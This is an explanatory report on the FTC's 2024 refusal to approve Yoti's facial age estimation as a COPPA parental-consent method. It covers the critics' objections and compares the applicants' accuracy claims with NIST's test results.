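# The FTC's 2024 refusal to approve facial age estimation for parental consent under COPPA

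## What were the FTC and the applicants deciding about?

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) is the US law on collecting personal data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, applies the Act through a regulation called the COPPA Rule, which requires a company to get a parent's permission before collecting a child's data and to make a reasonable check that the person giving permission is the parent. In June 2023 three organisations asked the FTC to accept a new way of checking, in which software estimates a person's age from a selfie and passes anyone it estimates to be 25 or older. The applicants were the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which assigns age ratings to video games; Yoti, a digital identity company in London; and SuperAwesome, which supplies technology for children's online services.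 The FTC denied the application on 29 March 2024 but took no position on its merits and left the applicants free to apply again.

### Consent under COPPA

COPPA's consent requirement applies to any operator of a website or online service directed to children under 13, and to any other operator that knows it is collecting data from a child of that age. Before collecting a child's personal data, the operator must tell the parent what it wants and why, and must obtain "verifiable parental consent". The data covered include names and addresses, photographs and voice recordings of the child, and cookies that recognise a user across different sites. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the government's continuously updated online text of the regulation, requires any consent method to be "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology" to ensure that the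 person consenting is the child's parent. A method can meet this standard without proving that the person is the parent.

The Rule then lists methods that meet the test. As of August 2026 there were nine:

- a consent form that the parent signs and returns by post, fax or scan;
- a credit card, debit card or other online payment used in a transaction, if the payment system notifies the account holder of each transaction;
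- a call to a toll-free number with trained staff;
- a video call with trained staff;
- a check of government-issued ID against a database, after which the operator promptly deletes the ID;
- multiple-choice questions too hard for a child of 12 or younger in the household;
- an authenticated photo ID that software matches to a fresh picture of the parent's face, with trained staff confirming the match;
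- an email plus a further confirming step, for operators that do not disclose the child's data;
- a text message plus a further confirming step, under the same restriction.

There were fewer methods to choose from in 2024, when the law firm Alston & Bird (2024) counted seven recognised ones. According to Inside Privacy's *Federal Trade Commission Updates, Streamlines COPPA FAQs*, the household questions and the face match were already acceptable by then only because the FTC had approved an application for each.

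None of these methods proves that the person giving consent is the child's parent. A card payment shows that someone can use an account, and an ID check shows who someone is. At best, the operator learns that an adult, possibly a named one, gave consent. An uncle with a driving licence would pass an ID check as easily as a father. The FTC has accepted this gap for years, so it could hardly have refused facial age estimation merely because a selfie does not prove parenthood.

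A company can ask the FTC to approve a consent method that is not on the list. The company files a detailed description of the method and an analysis of how it meets the consent test, the FTC publishes the request for comment, and a written decision is due within 120 days. The deadline for this application was 2 October 2023, but the FTC extended it twice, finally to 29 March 2024. If a method puts anyone's personal information at risk, the benefit to consumers and businesses must also outweigh that risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Approves Facial Recognition as Method of Obtaining Parental Consent* (2016). In its call for comments, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule Proposed Parental Consent Method*, the FTC asked about both conditions, whether an existing method already covered the proposal, and whether errors would fall more heavily on particular demographic groups.

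Once the FTC approves a method, any company may use it, as the agency pointed out when it ruled on an earlier request. The three applicants were therefore asking for an approval that Yoti's competitors could rely on too.

### Two decisions from 2015

The FTC had ruled on several such requests before, and two of them show how it interprets the test. The company AgeCheq proposed a form that a parent would complete on a phone by entering a name, address, birth year and mobile number, typing in a code received by text message or automated call, and adding a digital signature. The FTC refused in January 2015, and its letter, *AgeCheq Inc.'s Application for Approval of Verifiable Parental Consent Method* (2015), gives two grounds. The first was technical. The Rule let an operator collect only online contact details, such as an email address, to start the consent process, and a home address or mobile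 number did not qualify. That ground has since weakened, because the Rule now counts a mobile number as contact information if the operator uses it only to text a parent about consent.

The other ground still stands. According to the letter, AgeCheq's method "authenticates the device rather than the user". Because the process didn't examine the person, a child using their own phone or a parent's could invent a birth year, receive the code and sign.

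Ten months later the FTC approved a method from Jest8 Limited, trading as Riyo. The FTC's *Jest8 Limited's (Trading As Riyo) Application for Approval* (2015) describes it in two steps. First, the parent photographs a driving licence or passport, and software examines the fonts, holograms and microprint to confirm the document is genuine. The parent then takes a selfie, and the software checks for facial movement, to rule out a photograph of a photograph, and compares the face with the one on the document. Trained staff check the match, and the company deletes the identity information within five minutes. The FTC found the method similar to the ID check already in the Rule but more rigorous, because it also tests whether the person at the camera is the person on the document.

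The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that Riyo's system confirmed the card holder's identity but not whether the holder was the child's parent. The FTC answered that it had dealt with that concern in 2013, when it put government ID on the list. It had reasoned that ID shows the person is "likely to be the parent" and that prompt deletion keeps the privacy risk small. The group also pointed out that children can hold passports. The FTC replied that the software reads the date of birth and can block an underage holder.

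The selfie proposal falls between these two methods. It examines a live face, as Riyo's method does and AgeCheq's did not, but it uses no identity document, so the operator gets no date of birth and never learns who the parent is. The method therefore depends entirely on how accurately software can estimate a person's age. An earlier refusal suggested that the FTC would want evidence of that accuracy. It had rejected a method from a company called AssertID, which proposed to verify parents through their social connections, because there was not yet enough research or market testing to show that it worked.

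### The applicants

The ESRB was the only applicant with a formal role under COPPA. The video game industry's trade association set up the ESRB in 1994 as a self-regulatory body, and since 2001 the ESRB has run a COPPA "safe harbor", an FTC-approved self-regulation program. A company that follows the program's guidelines counts as complying with most of the Rule. Nearly 40 companies belonged to the program in 2023, according to ESRB, Yoti and SuperAwesome's *Application for Approval of a Verifiable Parental Consent Method* (2023).

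A safe harbor program can also approve a new consent method for its own members if it judges that the method meets the test. The ESRB could therefore have approved facial age estimation for its members on its own, but it chose to seek the FTC's approval, citing the intense interest in children's privacy and the agency's continuing review of the Rule.

Yoti, founded in 2014, made the software. SuperAwesome, founded in 2013, ran Kids Web Services, the toolkit that would deliver it to parents. Game and app developers use the toolkit to collect parental consent, and it has been free to them since 2021. Epic Games, a large game company, bought SuperAwesome in 2020 and used the toolkit itself. Epic had reason to care about consent because it had agreed in 2022 to pay a $275 million penalty for COPPA violations, according to PC Gamer's *US government denies ESRB's AI-powered face-scanning 'age estimation'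 proposal*. The applicants disclosed that SuperAwesome was a member of the ESRB's program and that the ESRB, its co-applicant, had certified Kids Web Services as compliant with COPPA.

One of the applicants changed while the request was pending. In September 2023 SuperAwesome (2023) announced that its managers would buy most of the company back from Epic. The sale closed in January 2024, but Kids Web Services stayed with an Epic subsidiary, as Epic Games notes. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Denies Parental Consent Application Pending NIST Report* (2024) accordingly names Kids Web Services as the third applicant, as did the ESRB in its statement to PC Gamer. The FTC's own announcement of the refusal still named SuperAwesome.

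### From a face to a number

Yoti trained its software on millions of photographs of faces, each labelled with the person's month and year of birth. Many came from users of Yoti's identity app, and the company gathered more in countries including Kenya, Mexico and India to widen the range of faces. The software is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of small calculations. During training, the network adjusts those calculations to match patterns in the pixels to the known ages. For a new selfie, the system cuts out the face, converts its pixels to numbers and runs them through the layers to produce a single estimated age.

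Facial recognition also starts from a picture of a face, but it measures the face's distinctive features and looks for a match with a stored image or template, as Riyo's system does with a passport photo. Age estimation does not compare the face with a stored image or template. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, studied Yoti's tool and concluded in 2022 that it sorts people by age without uniquely identifying them. ESRB, Yoti and SuperAwesome quoted this finding at length. *FPF Comments re Project No. P235402* (2023), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, agreed that the risks are distinct from those of recognition and added that any approval should require companies to keep privacy safeguards in place.

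The distinction, though, concerns what the software does with the picture, not what the company collects. Yoti still receives a photograph of the parent's face, which counts as biometric information under the FTC's May 2023 policy statement on the subject. The applicants argued that the definition ultimately depends on whether the data could identify someone, and that an age cannot. This is true of the estimated age but not of the photograph, which is protected by being deleted.

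### One parent's path through the check

Suppose a ten-year-old opens a game and enters their real age. The game asks for a parent's email address, which the Rule allows an operator to collect for this purpose. The parent receives the notice that COPPA requires, chooses the child's permissions, and then learns that the game needs to verify that an adult is answering. A menu lists several methods, such as a payment card, a Social Security number or a face scan.

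A parent who picks the face scan reads how it works, agrees to it and lets the game use the camera. An on-screen guide helps the parent position their face and takes the picture. The parent cannot upload an existing photograph, and a liveness test checks that the camera sees a live person, not a picture. The selfie travels encrypted to Yoti's server, which estimates the parent's age in less than a second on average and compares the estimate with the threshold of 25. The game's operator receives only a yes or a no. Yoti deletes the image at once and does not use it for training.

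The threshold is 25, seven years above the age of adulthood, because the estimate is imprecise and a lower threshold would let more teenagers through. As a result, a 23-year-old mother fails even when the software estimates her age correctly. The applicants thought this would affect few parents, since by their reading of federal birth data 98.2% of mothers of children aged six or over are older than 25.

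What happens to someone who fails depends partly on how the operator has set up the system. If the estimate falls between 18 and 25, or the result is otherwise uncertain, the parent goes back to the menu and chooses a method that requires a card, a licence or a Social Security number. If the software classifies the person as a minor, the operator refuses the consent and refers them to customer support in case of a mistake. Elsewhere in the application, however, the applicants say that any parent who thinks the result is wrong can go back and use another method. Either way, a parent with neither a card nor ID has no obvious alternative after a wrong result.

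### The case for approval

Parents who lack the documents needed for the usual consent methods were central to the applicants' argument. Those methods require a payment card, an identity document or a Social Security number, and many Americans lack at least one of these. ESRB, Yoti and SuperAwesome cited estimates that 4.5% of US households had no bank account in 2021, that 17% had no credit card and that 15.9% of eligible Americans had no valid driving licence. People on low incomes and members of ethnic minorities are less likely to have photo ID. "Everyone has a face", the applicants wrote. Parents who do have the documents would also benefit, because they would not have to share them.

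The applicants also argued that a child would find it harder to use someone else's face than someone else's card. A child can take a card from a parent's wallet, but a 14-year-old brother or an 18-year-old babysitter would not pass a face scan with an age threshold of 25, although a 30-year-old babysitter would. The applicants put the chance of someone under 18 passing at 0.03%.

The applicants also cited use abroad, where Yoti and SuperAwesome had carried out more than 4.8 million age estimations for parental consent since 2022. When people could choose between methods, 50% to 80% took the face scan, depending on the country and the alternatives. The exception was Brazil, where users preferred to type in their national identity number, which nearly everyone there knows.

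Face scans also produced usable results more often than the other methods. In 2.1 million verifications through Kids Web Services between February and April 2023, 35% of payment card checks, 34% of Social Security number checks and 50% of identity document scans produced no usable result. At most 3% of face scans failed in this way, usually because of bad light, a smudged lens or an old device.

That comparison makes the face scan look more successful than it was, because "no usable result" leaves out the people whom the system turned away. Another 6 to 7% of scans failed the liveness test. In the UK and eight EU countries, 33 to 36% of the age estimates were below the threshold, so about a third of those checks also ended without consent, much the same share as for cards. The applicants thought this showed the method was working. They said that most of the people it rejected were children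 and teenagers trying to get round the check, whereas a failed card payment usually meant a frustrated parent. They may well have been right, but they based that claim on the software's own age estimates.

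## What did critics object to, and why did the FTC refuse?

The FTC received 354 comments on the application. Opponents doubted the privacy protections and the software's accuracy, and worried about deepfakes, computer-generated images or video realistic enough to pass for a real person. Supporters thought the method was similar to those already approved and had adequate safeguards, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *FTC denies facial age estimation as verification tactic*. The applicants' replies to these objections come from the case they made in June 2023, before anyone had commented.

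### Whether the adult is the parent

Most of the objections appear in *Request for Comment on Proposed Parental Consent Method Submitted by Yoti, Inc* (2023), a joint comment by three advocacy groups: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) and Fairplay, which monitors marketing to children. The groups doubted that the method counted as parental consent at all. The email address the child supplies could be anyone's, so nothing connects the adult who takes the scan to the child. The groups also said the applicants had offered no evidence that age is a reliable proxy for parenthood.

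The applicants replied that no approved method proves parenthood and cited the FTC's answer to the CDD in the Riyo decision. TechFreedom (2023), a technology policy think tank, agreed that the FTC had already decided the point and should not refuse the application on that ground.

This argument from precedent is strong, but it doesn't answer a narrower objection from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which neither supported nor opposed the application. CDT (2023) accepted that the approved methods do not prove parenthood, but argued that they combine several pieces of evidence and take some effort, which makes it less likely that someone other than the parent will complete them. For example, Imperium's method, which the FTC approved in 2013, checks that the adult and child share an address and that the adult is at least 16 years older. It then confirms the adult's identity with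 part of a Social Security number or, if that fails, with personal questions. The selfie, by contrast, supplies one piece of evidence and takes almost no effort. CDT feared that an adult grooming a child might be willing to show their face to a camera but not to hand over an ID. A nanny who disagreed with the parents' rules could also use the scan to get around them.

PRIVO (2023), which provides parental consent services and so had a commercial interest in the outcome, argued that an anonymous face scan leaves no record to discourage cheating, unlike a signed form or an unfamiliar charge on a card statement. It cited a warning from another company, Aristotle International, that adults might scan their faces for hundreds or thousands of children in return for small payments. PRIVO added that children could pay in game currency, and that the adult could manipulate a child who failed to pay.

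PRIVO also described a simpler trick, in which a child creates an email address for a parent, opens the message and holds the phone up to the real parent, saying that the app guesses whether people are over 25. The parent looks into the camera and passes the age check without having seen the notice or agreed to anything.

Some of these tricks would also work against approved methods. A child can forge a signature on a form, and CDT conceded that people could abuse almost any method. The applicants answered that the threshold of 25 keeps out teenage siblings and young babysitters. They inferred from the ages of the people the system rejected that many children were asking siblings or friends aged 13 and over to take the scan for them. The threshold stops these helpers if they look younger than 25, but it would not stop an aunt, a neighbour or a paid stranger, and the applicants did not estimate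 how often such people took part. They showed that the FTC could approve a method that does not prove parenthood, but not that an adult who passes this check is as likely to be the parent as one who passes the others.

CDT also warned that a decision would matter beyond COPPA, because lawmakers and companies would look to the FTC's view of what counts as evidence of parenthood. Bills then before Congress would have required parental consent for teenagers' social media accounts.

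### Privacy and the demand for an audit

The applicants wrote that their method "does not retain any information about parents, including their images". EPIC, CDD and Fairplay found that this was contradicted by the applicants' mock-up of the screens a parent would see, which included the notice "SuperAwesome will remember that you have verified your age". The notice applied whenever the parent used the same email address for another game or service that used the company's technology. The groups also noted that the application explained what would happen to the photograph but not to the age estimate, location data, internet addresses or usage statistics.

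The groups were right on the wording, because the applicants had promised that the method would not retain "any information". The two statements would be compatible if the promise covered only Yoti, which can delete the photograph while SuperAwesome keeps a record that a particular email address belongs to a verified adult. That record is far less sensitive than a photograph and saves the parent from repeating the scan.

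The groups said they would oppose approval unless an independent audit showed that Yoti's privacy practices were sound. They wanted the auditor to check whether Yoti transmitted the photographs securely and really deleted them, what other data it collected or disclosed, and whether the system was biased against particular groups of people.

ESRB, Yoti and SuperAwesome had pointed to reviews by the UK's data protection regulator. In 2021 the regulator carried out a voluntary audit of Yoti's app and found "a high level of assurance" and little that needed improvement. But the app is a digital wallet for identity documents, separate from the parental consent service. The regulator's 2022 finding that age estimation does not identify people relied on Yoti's own explanation of how the tool worked. Neither review establishes what happens to parents' photographs in the consent service, which the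 groups had asked about.

PRIVO was more concerned about photographs of children. It argued that children would try the scan themselves, so Yoti would receive pictures of their faces before any parent knew, and that the COPPA Rule does not let an operator collect images of a child's face at that stage. The applicants wrote that the method collects nothing from the child except the parent's email address. Yet they attributed most of the rejected scans in Europe to children and teenagers trying to get round the check. If any of them were under 13, a similar service in the US would be collecting data that COPPA protects. Deleting the pictures quickly would limit the harm, but the company would still have collected them.

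PRIVO and CDT noted that software could analyse the face on the user's own device, so no picture would leave it. CDT added that older phones might not be powerful enough.

Critics disagreed about the remedy. EPIC, CDD and Fairplay wanted companies to hold less data about parents, while PRIVO wanted stronger evidence of who had given consent, which usually means collecting more. Some supporters liked the method mainly because it was anonymous. The Toy Association praised it for being easy to use and not trying to identify anyone (*Toy Association Submits Comments to FTC on New Method*, 2023). An operator that never learns who the parent is holds less data that could leak, but it also has less evidence that the person who consented was the parent.

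EPIC, CDD and Fairplay also argued that parents did not need a face scan because the Rule already allows signed forms and household questions. The signed form weakens the applicants' argument about parents without documents, since it requires neither a payment card nor an ID, but it is much slower than a selfie.

### The Spanish fine

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, fined Yoti €950,000 on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Agency imposed a total fine of EUR 950'000* (2026). The case concerned a different product, the Digital ID app that the UK regulator had audited. According to PPC Land's *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures*, €500,000 was for unlawfully processing biometric data and €200,000 for failing to obtain valid consent to use data for research and development. The remaining €250,000 was for how long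 Yoti kept data. The biometric data came from facial recognition, not age estimation, as the app matched users' faces after they had uploaded an identity document.

Yoti appealed to the Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish national court. In September 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the app from Spain while the appeal was pending (Burt, 2026, *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*). Existing users could keep the app but would no longer receive updates (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*).

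The fine bears on the source of Yoti's training data, but it is not evidence that Yoti kept photographs of parents who took an age check. The applicants had told the FTC that Yoti collected its training photographs through the app in accordance with EU data protection law, and the Spanish agency has now found that the app's consent for research was invalid under that law. The finding does not prove that Yoti obtained those particular photographs unlawfully, and the court may overturn it, but it gives the FTC a reason to have someone check such assurances independently.

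### Parents the method would turn away

EPIC, CDD and Fairplay objected that the method would not work for parents aged 18 to 25. The applicants acknowledged that people aged 18 to 24 would fail but expected few of them to be parents. About 5% of their age estimates fell in that range, and they calculated from US birth data that 2.74% of women of that age had a child between 6 and 12. After allowing for errors in the software, they concluded that about 0.11% of all checks would wrongly reject a parent for this reason.

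The 0.11% figure understates the problem. COPPA protects all children under 13, but the applicants counted only mothers of children aged six or over, which excludes a 24-year-old mother of a four-year-old. The calculation also leaves out fathers and young legal guardians, such as a 22-year-old raising a younger brother. And the figure is a share of all checks, while the system is designed to reject every parent under 25.

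TechFreedom thought it was enough that people the system rejected could use a payment card or an ID instead, but this doesn't help young parents who have neither.

CDT said the software's errors might differ by sex and skin tone. The applicants had measured these differences and considered them too small to matter, but CDT asked the FTC to say how large a difference would be unacceptable, since other companies' software might perform worse. The applicants had broken down their results only by age, sex and skin tone, and CDT also asked about groups these figures did not cover. Software trained on too narrow a range of faces might misjudge the ages of transgender people who take puberty blockers. A disability might affect a person's facial features or make it hard to hold a phone steady.

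### Accuracy and deepfakes

TechFreedom supported the application on a condition about accuracy. It considered the software good enough to show that someone was probably old enough to be a parent, but not to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. It asked the FTC to say so in any approval, because lawmakers might otherwise assume that websites could use the software to separate teenagers from adults. The applicants could agree with most of this, since they had set the threshold at 25 to avoid making that distinction.

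PRIVO warned that a single successful deepfake could circulate around a school and open many children's accounts, with no way to trace who had made it. The applicants relied on the liveness test and on preventing users from uploading existing images. These are sensible defences against a child holding up a photograph. But the applicants described the test as a way to detect a static image and did not discuss computer-generated video, so they left the objection largely unanswered.

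Most of the accuracy evidence came from Yoti's own tests and from records of checks the applicants had run. A British certification body, the Age Check Certification Scheme, had tested an earlier version of the software and reviewed Yoti's methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face-analysis software, had not yet published any results. Yoti submitted its software to NIST in September 2023, three months after applying to the FTC.

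### From application to refusal

The applicants filed on 2 June 2023. The FTC published the request on 20 July and took comments until 21 August. In September the FTC gave itself another 120 days to review them and later added 60 more, which moved the deadline to 29 March 2024. The commissioners approved both extensions 3-0.

Shortly before that deadline, the applicants asked the FTC to delay its decision by another 90 days so that it could consider NIST's results. Hunton Andrews Kurth dates the request to 20 March and PC Gamer to 22 March. The FTC instead voted 4-0 on 29 March to deny the application without prejudice.

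The agency agreed that NIST's report would help it judge the method. However, it did not have enough information to be confident that it could receive and analyse the results within 90 days, according to Nextgov's *FTC rejects software companies’ bid to use facial recognition*. Willkie's *FTC rejects facial analysis technology for COPPA parental consent…for now* (2024) explains that a new application would also let the public comment on the results. The 2023 commenters had argued about accuracy without NIST figures, and a delay alone would not have given them another chance to respond.

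This choice meant that the applicants would have to file again and go through another round of comments. They had expected a much shorter wait. Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, said that NIST planned to publish on 10 April at a conference in Manchester, according to Biometric Update's *FTC passes on biometric age estimation approval request from Yoti and partners*.

NIST published its report at the end of May, about two months after the refusal, so the FTC had been right to doubt the schedule. Even so, a 90-day stay from 29 March would have left the agency about four weeks after publication. That might have been enough for its staff to read the report, but hardly enough for a new round of public comment, since the first had lasted a month.

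### What "no position on the merits" meant

The FTC said in its announcement that it was "taking no position on the merits of the application". It neither accepted nor rejected the criticisms that the software was inaccurate, that the privacy risks outweighed the benefits, or that an adult's face was insufficient evidence of parenthood. The applicants could reapply with the same method and new evidence, but the FTC gave no sign that it would then approve the method.

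After the refusal, companies that used the method could not cite FTC approval and risked having to defend it themselves. The ESRB could still approve the method for members of its own safe harbor program, since the FTC had not ruled that the method failed the consent test.

Some reports misstated the reason for the denial. RTTNews' *FTC rejects ESRB's proposal regarding age estimation technology* attributed it to a conflict with COPPA, which the FTC never claimed. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2024) welcomed the decision as a rejection of facial recognition and cited that technology's record of errors affecting people who are not white, male and affluent. Julie Dawson, Yoti's chief policy and regulatory officer, replied that the software estimates age without recognising anyone. She was right about how the software works, but age estimates can also be less accurate for some groups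 than for others.

The security engineer Alec Muffett, who dislikes Yoti's business, warned other critics against celebrating. In *US FTC (temporarily) declines to approve “Age Estimation”*, he interpreted the decision as a postponement until NIST produced a report that he expected to be favourable.

Tombs acknowledged that independent results for different ages, sexes and ethnic groups would help the FTC before it made such an important decision. The ESRB said it was disappointed that the agency would neither rule on the substance nor wait, but it remained hopeful because the FTC had recently said it welcomed new consent methods. The ESRB said it had not decided whether to apply again when asked about its plans.

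## How accurate is the method, and for whom?

The applicants told the FTC that only 3 in 10,000 people under 18 (0.03%) would pass the face scan. In the federal test that the FTC declined to wait for, the software that Yoti submitted in 2023 passed about 2% of 14-year-olds and 11% of 17-year-olds at the same age threshold of 25. The two tests used different photographs, which probably accounts for part of the gap, but the published data cannot show how much.

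### The applicants' figures

The 3 in 10,000 is a false positive rate, the share of people below the legal age whom the system estimates to be at or above the threshold. ESRB, Yoti and SuperAwesome took it from Yoti's tests of its March 2023 model on people aged 6 to 17. With the threshold at 25, the rate was 0.03% overall, 0.04% for girls and 0.02% for boys. Across skin tones it ranged from 0.01% to 0.04%. Lowering the threshold to 21 raised the overall rate to 0.4%. The applicants thought existing methods probably did worse, but gave no false positive rates for them.

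The applicants claimed an accuracy of 99.97%, but used the number in two senses. In a footnote, it is the share of people passing the scan who are adults. Elsewhere, it is the share of young people the threshold stops, up from the 98.89% that the Age Check Certification Scheme measured in 2020 for people aged about 18.

The share of minors who pass can be very different from the share of minors among those who pass. Suppose the software passes 1% of minors and every adult. If 300 out of 10,000 users are minors, three get through, and 99.97% of the people who pass are adults. If 3,000 are minors, 30 get through and the share of adults drops to 99.6%, although the software has not changed. A high share of adults among those who pass may only mean that few minors tried. The applicants believed about a third of their European users were children or teenagers.

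That estimate came from the software itself, so the software's errors distort it. A 27-year-old mother is counted as a child caught posing as a parent if the software estimates her age as 23, and a 16-year-old is counted as a parent if it estimates the teenager's age as 27.

The relevant measure for adults is the false negative rate, the share of people old enough to pass whom the system estimates to be below the threshold. The applicants calculated it only for people over 25. The system wrongly rejected about 0.3% of people over 36 and 7.5% of those between 25 and 35, or 750 in every 10,000. The applicants, however, wrote that it might reject 168 in 10,000 adults aged 25 to 35, because they had weighted the rate by the ages of the people using the service. That weighting is reasonable for estimating the total number of complaints, but not a young parent's chance of rejection.

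Among people aged 25 to 35, the same weighting gave rejection rates of 1.5% for women and 0.7% for men, and between 0.8% and 2.8% depending on skin tone.

### What NIST tested

NIST published its first results in May 2024. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran software from six companies on about eleven million photographs that US government agencies already held, with the subjects' ages on record. NIST tested the version that Yoti submitted on 19 September 2023, yoti-001.

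More than half of the photographs came from visa applications in Mexico. The rest were webcam pictures of travellers at the US border, American arrest photographs, and portraits taken in US immigration offices. The immigration portraits are the most useful for judging the threshold because they include teenagers from many countries and vary little in quality. The subjects face the camera under good lighting, usually against a white background, and do not wear glasses.

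NIST tested only how well the software estimates age from a photograph. Nobody sat in front of a camera or retook a bad picture, and NIST did not try to fool the software with disguises, make-up or other tricks. The results therefore have no bearing on Yoti's liveness test or on the critics' fear of deepfakes. NIST set no pass mark, reasoning that different uses need different levels of accuracy.

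### Why the average error is not enough

Developers usually summarise accuracy as mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. This is a poor guide for parental consent, which depends more on how often the software overestimates a teenager's age by many years.

A program with a lower mean absolute error can still let more minors pass. For example, if a program estimates that ten 17-year-olds are all 20, its mean absolute error is three years, but none of them pass at a threshold of 25. A second program that estimates nine of their ages correctly and the tenth as 27 has a mean absolute error of one year and lets one of the ten pass.

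NIST's test had a similar result. The updated edition that Hanaoka and colleagues issued in August 2025 includes a program from the Slovak company Innovatrics that had the same mean absolute error as yoti-001, 3.4 years, on office portraits of girls aged 14 to 17. Innovatrics' program estimated the age of 2.4% of those girls as 25 or over, compared with 9.0% for Yoti's.

The next table shows the share of people at each age whom the software estimated to be 25 or older. It covers Yoti's 2023 entry, its July 2025 entry (yoti-003) and one of the strongest competitors, a June 2025 entry from the French company Idemia. Each figure is the average for twelve groups, one for each sex from each of six regions of birth.

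| True age | yoti-001 (2023) | yoti-003 (2025) | idemia-002 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 17 | 11.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 15.5% | 8.7% | 3.0% |

### A sixtyfold gap

The applicants' 0.03% covers ages 6 to 17, while these results start at 14. To compare them, we can assume in Yoti's favour that nobody aged 6 to 13 would pass, and weight all twelve ages equally. The four rates for yoti-001 from 14 to 17 add up to 22.9%, which averages 1.9% over the twelve ages, more than 60 times the applicants' figure. The same calculation for yoti-003 gives 1.1%, about 37 times the applicants' figure.

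The ages of the people Yoti tested cannot plausibly explain the whole gap, although Yoti may have tested more young children than teenagers, which would lower its average rate. If yoti-001 performed as it did in NIST's test, the overall rate would be 0.03% only if about one in 190 of the people tested were aged 14 to 17. With equal numbers at every age, that share would be one in three.

The type of photograph clearly affects the results. The border pictures are small, often poorly lit and sometimes taken at an angle. On these, yoti-001 passed 10.3% of boys and 19.6% of girls aged 14 to 17, compared with 1.2% and 9.0% on the office portraits. A selfie taken with Yoti's on-screen guide should be better than a border picture. It may also suit the software better than an office portrait, since Yoti trained it partly on photographs from its own app.

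The population may matter too. NIST's arrest photographs, which come from the US, allow a rough comparison at a threshold of 28. Among people aged 18 to 20 in those photographs, yoti-001 estimated the ages of 0.7% of the men and 5.7% of the women as 28 or over, an average of 3.2%. The average for the same ages in the office portraits was about 9%. Changing both the people and the type of photograph therefore cut the rate to roughly a third, a large effect but far less than sixtyfold.

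Another possible explanation is that Yoti's service rejects poor images, and an operator can send a user with an uncertain result to another method. The certification scheme's 98.89% likewise counted only results with a reported uncertainty below 4.6 years. In NIST's test, by contrast, yoti-001 produced an estimate for practically every office portrait. Rejecting poor images would not be a sufficient explanation by itself. The applicants said that at most 3% of live scans failed for that reason. Even if Yoti had discarded 3% of NIST's 17-year-olds, all of whom would otherwise have passed, about 8% of the rest would still have passed. Excluding uncertain estimates might remove many more errors, but neither the application nor NIST's report shows how many.

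The software versions may also differ. The applicants' rates come from the March 2023 model, and Yoti submitted its entry to NIST six months later. NIST describes the entries as prototypes that may not be finished products. Still, Yoti had little reason to send a weaker model to a public test.

To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same version, with the same filters, on both sets of photographs. NIST's 11% is therefore not a forecast of how many American 17-year-olds would pass a selfie check. The applicants' 0.03% is no better, because it is an average across teenagers and much younger children, who are far easier to tell from adults.

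### Children under 13

The office portraits and border pictures include no one younger than 14, so they leave out the children whom COPPA protects. NIST used the Mexican visa photographs to study younger children and found that age estimates were more accurate for them than for adults. The best program in the test by Hanaoka and colleagues had a mean absolute error of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

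That is encouraging, although it is not a false positive rate. For a ten-year-old to pass, the software would have to overestimate the child's age by at least 15 years. In the office portraits, yoti-001's rate fell by roughly half with each year of age from 17 down to 14. If it kept falling at that pace, about 0.5% of 12-year-olds and 0.1% of ten-year-olds would pass. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that few children under 13 would get through on their own. They would have a better chance if they asked a teenager for help, which the applicants thought many children in Europe were already doing.

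### The 18-year-old babysitter

The applicants assured the FTC that neither a 14-year-old sibling nor an 18-year-old babysitter would be able to pass. NIST's results nearly support the claim about the sibling, since yoti-001 estimated that fewer than 2% of 14-year-olds were 25 or over. But the claim about the babysitter was wrong, as yoti-001 passed 15.5% of 18-year-olds.

A female babysitter would be much more likely to pass as a parent than a male one. Depending on region of birth, yoti-001 passed 19 to 32% of 18-year-old women and 3 to 10% of 18-year-old men. The 2025 version passed 5 to 19% of the women and 0.5 to 6% of the men. A 20-year-old babysitter would pass more often, since yoti-001 passed 33% of people that age and yoti-003 passed 24%. When the limit is 18, NIST does not count a pass at 20 as an error, because the person is an adult. It is still a problem for parental consent,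 since hardly any 20-year-olds have a child old enough to open a game account.

These rates are for a single photograph, but an operator can let a rejected user start again. Hanaoka and colleagues showed how much estimates for the same face can vary, using self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken every day since 2000 in nearly the same pose. Even for the steadiest of the six programs, the error had a standard deviation of more than two years. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates changed as the subject talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher with thick-rimmed glasses.

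A babysitter who narrowly failed could therefore put on glasses and try again. If the attempts were independent, a 15.5% chance of passing would rise to 29% after two attempts. The real increase would be smaller, because software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same face. For instance, all six programs consistently overestimated Kalina's age.

### Girls, boys and region of birth

The difference between the sexes extends beyond babysitters. In the office portraits of people aged 14 to 17, yoti-001 passed 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys. The applicants had also reported a higher rate for girls, but their gap was 0.02 percentage points, compared with nearly eight in NIST's results.

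The rate for yoti-001 also varied by region of birth. Among 17-year-old girls, it ranged from 14% for those born in East Asia to 24% for those born in West Africa. Among boys of that age, it ranged from 0.3% for Eastern Europe to 8% for West Africa. Some of these groups are small. For example, the test included only 316 portraits of 17-year-old West African boys, so their true rate could be about three percentage points higher or lower.

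The Eastern European results also help explain the sixtyfold gap. Yoti-001 did almost as well as the applicants had claimed for boys from that region, but it passed 19% of the 17-year-old girls. A test population with more Europeans would therefore not by itself bring the overall rate down to 0.03%.

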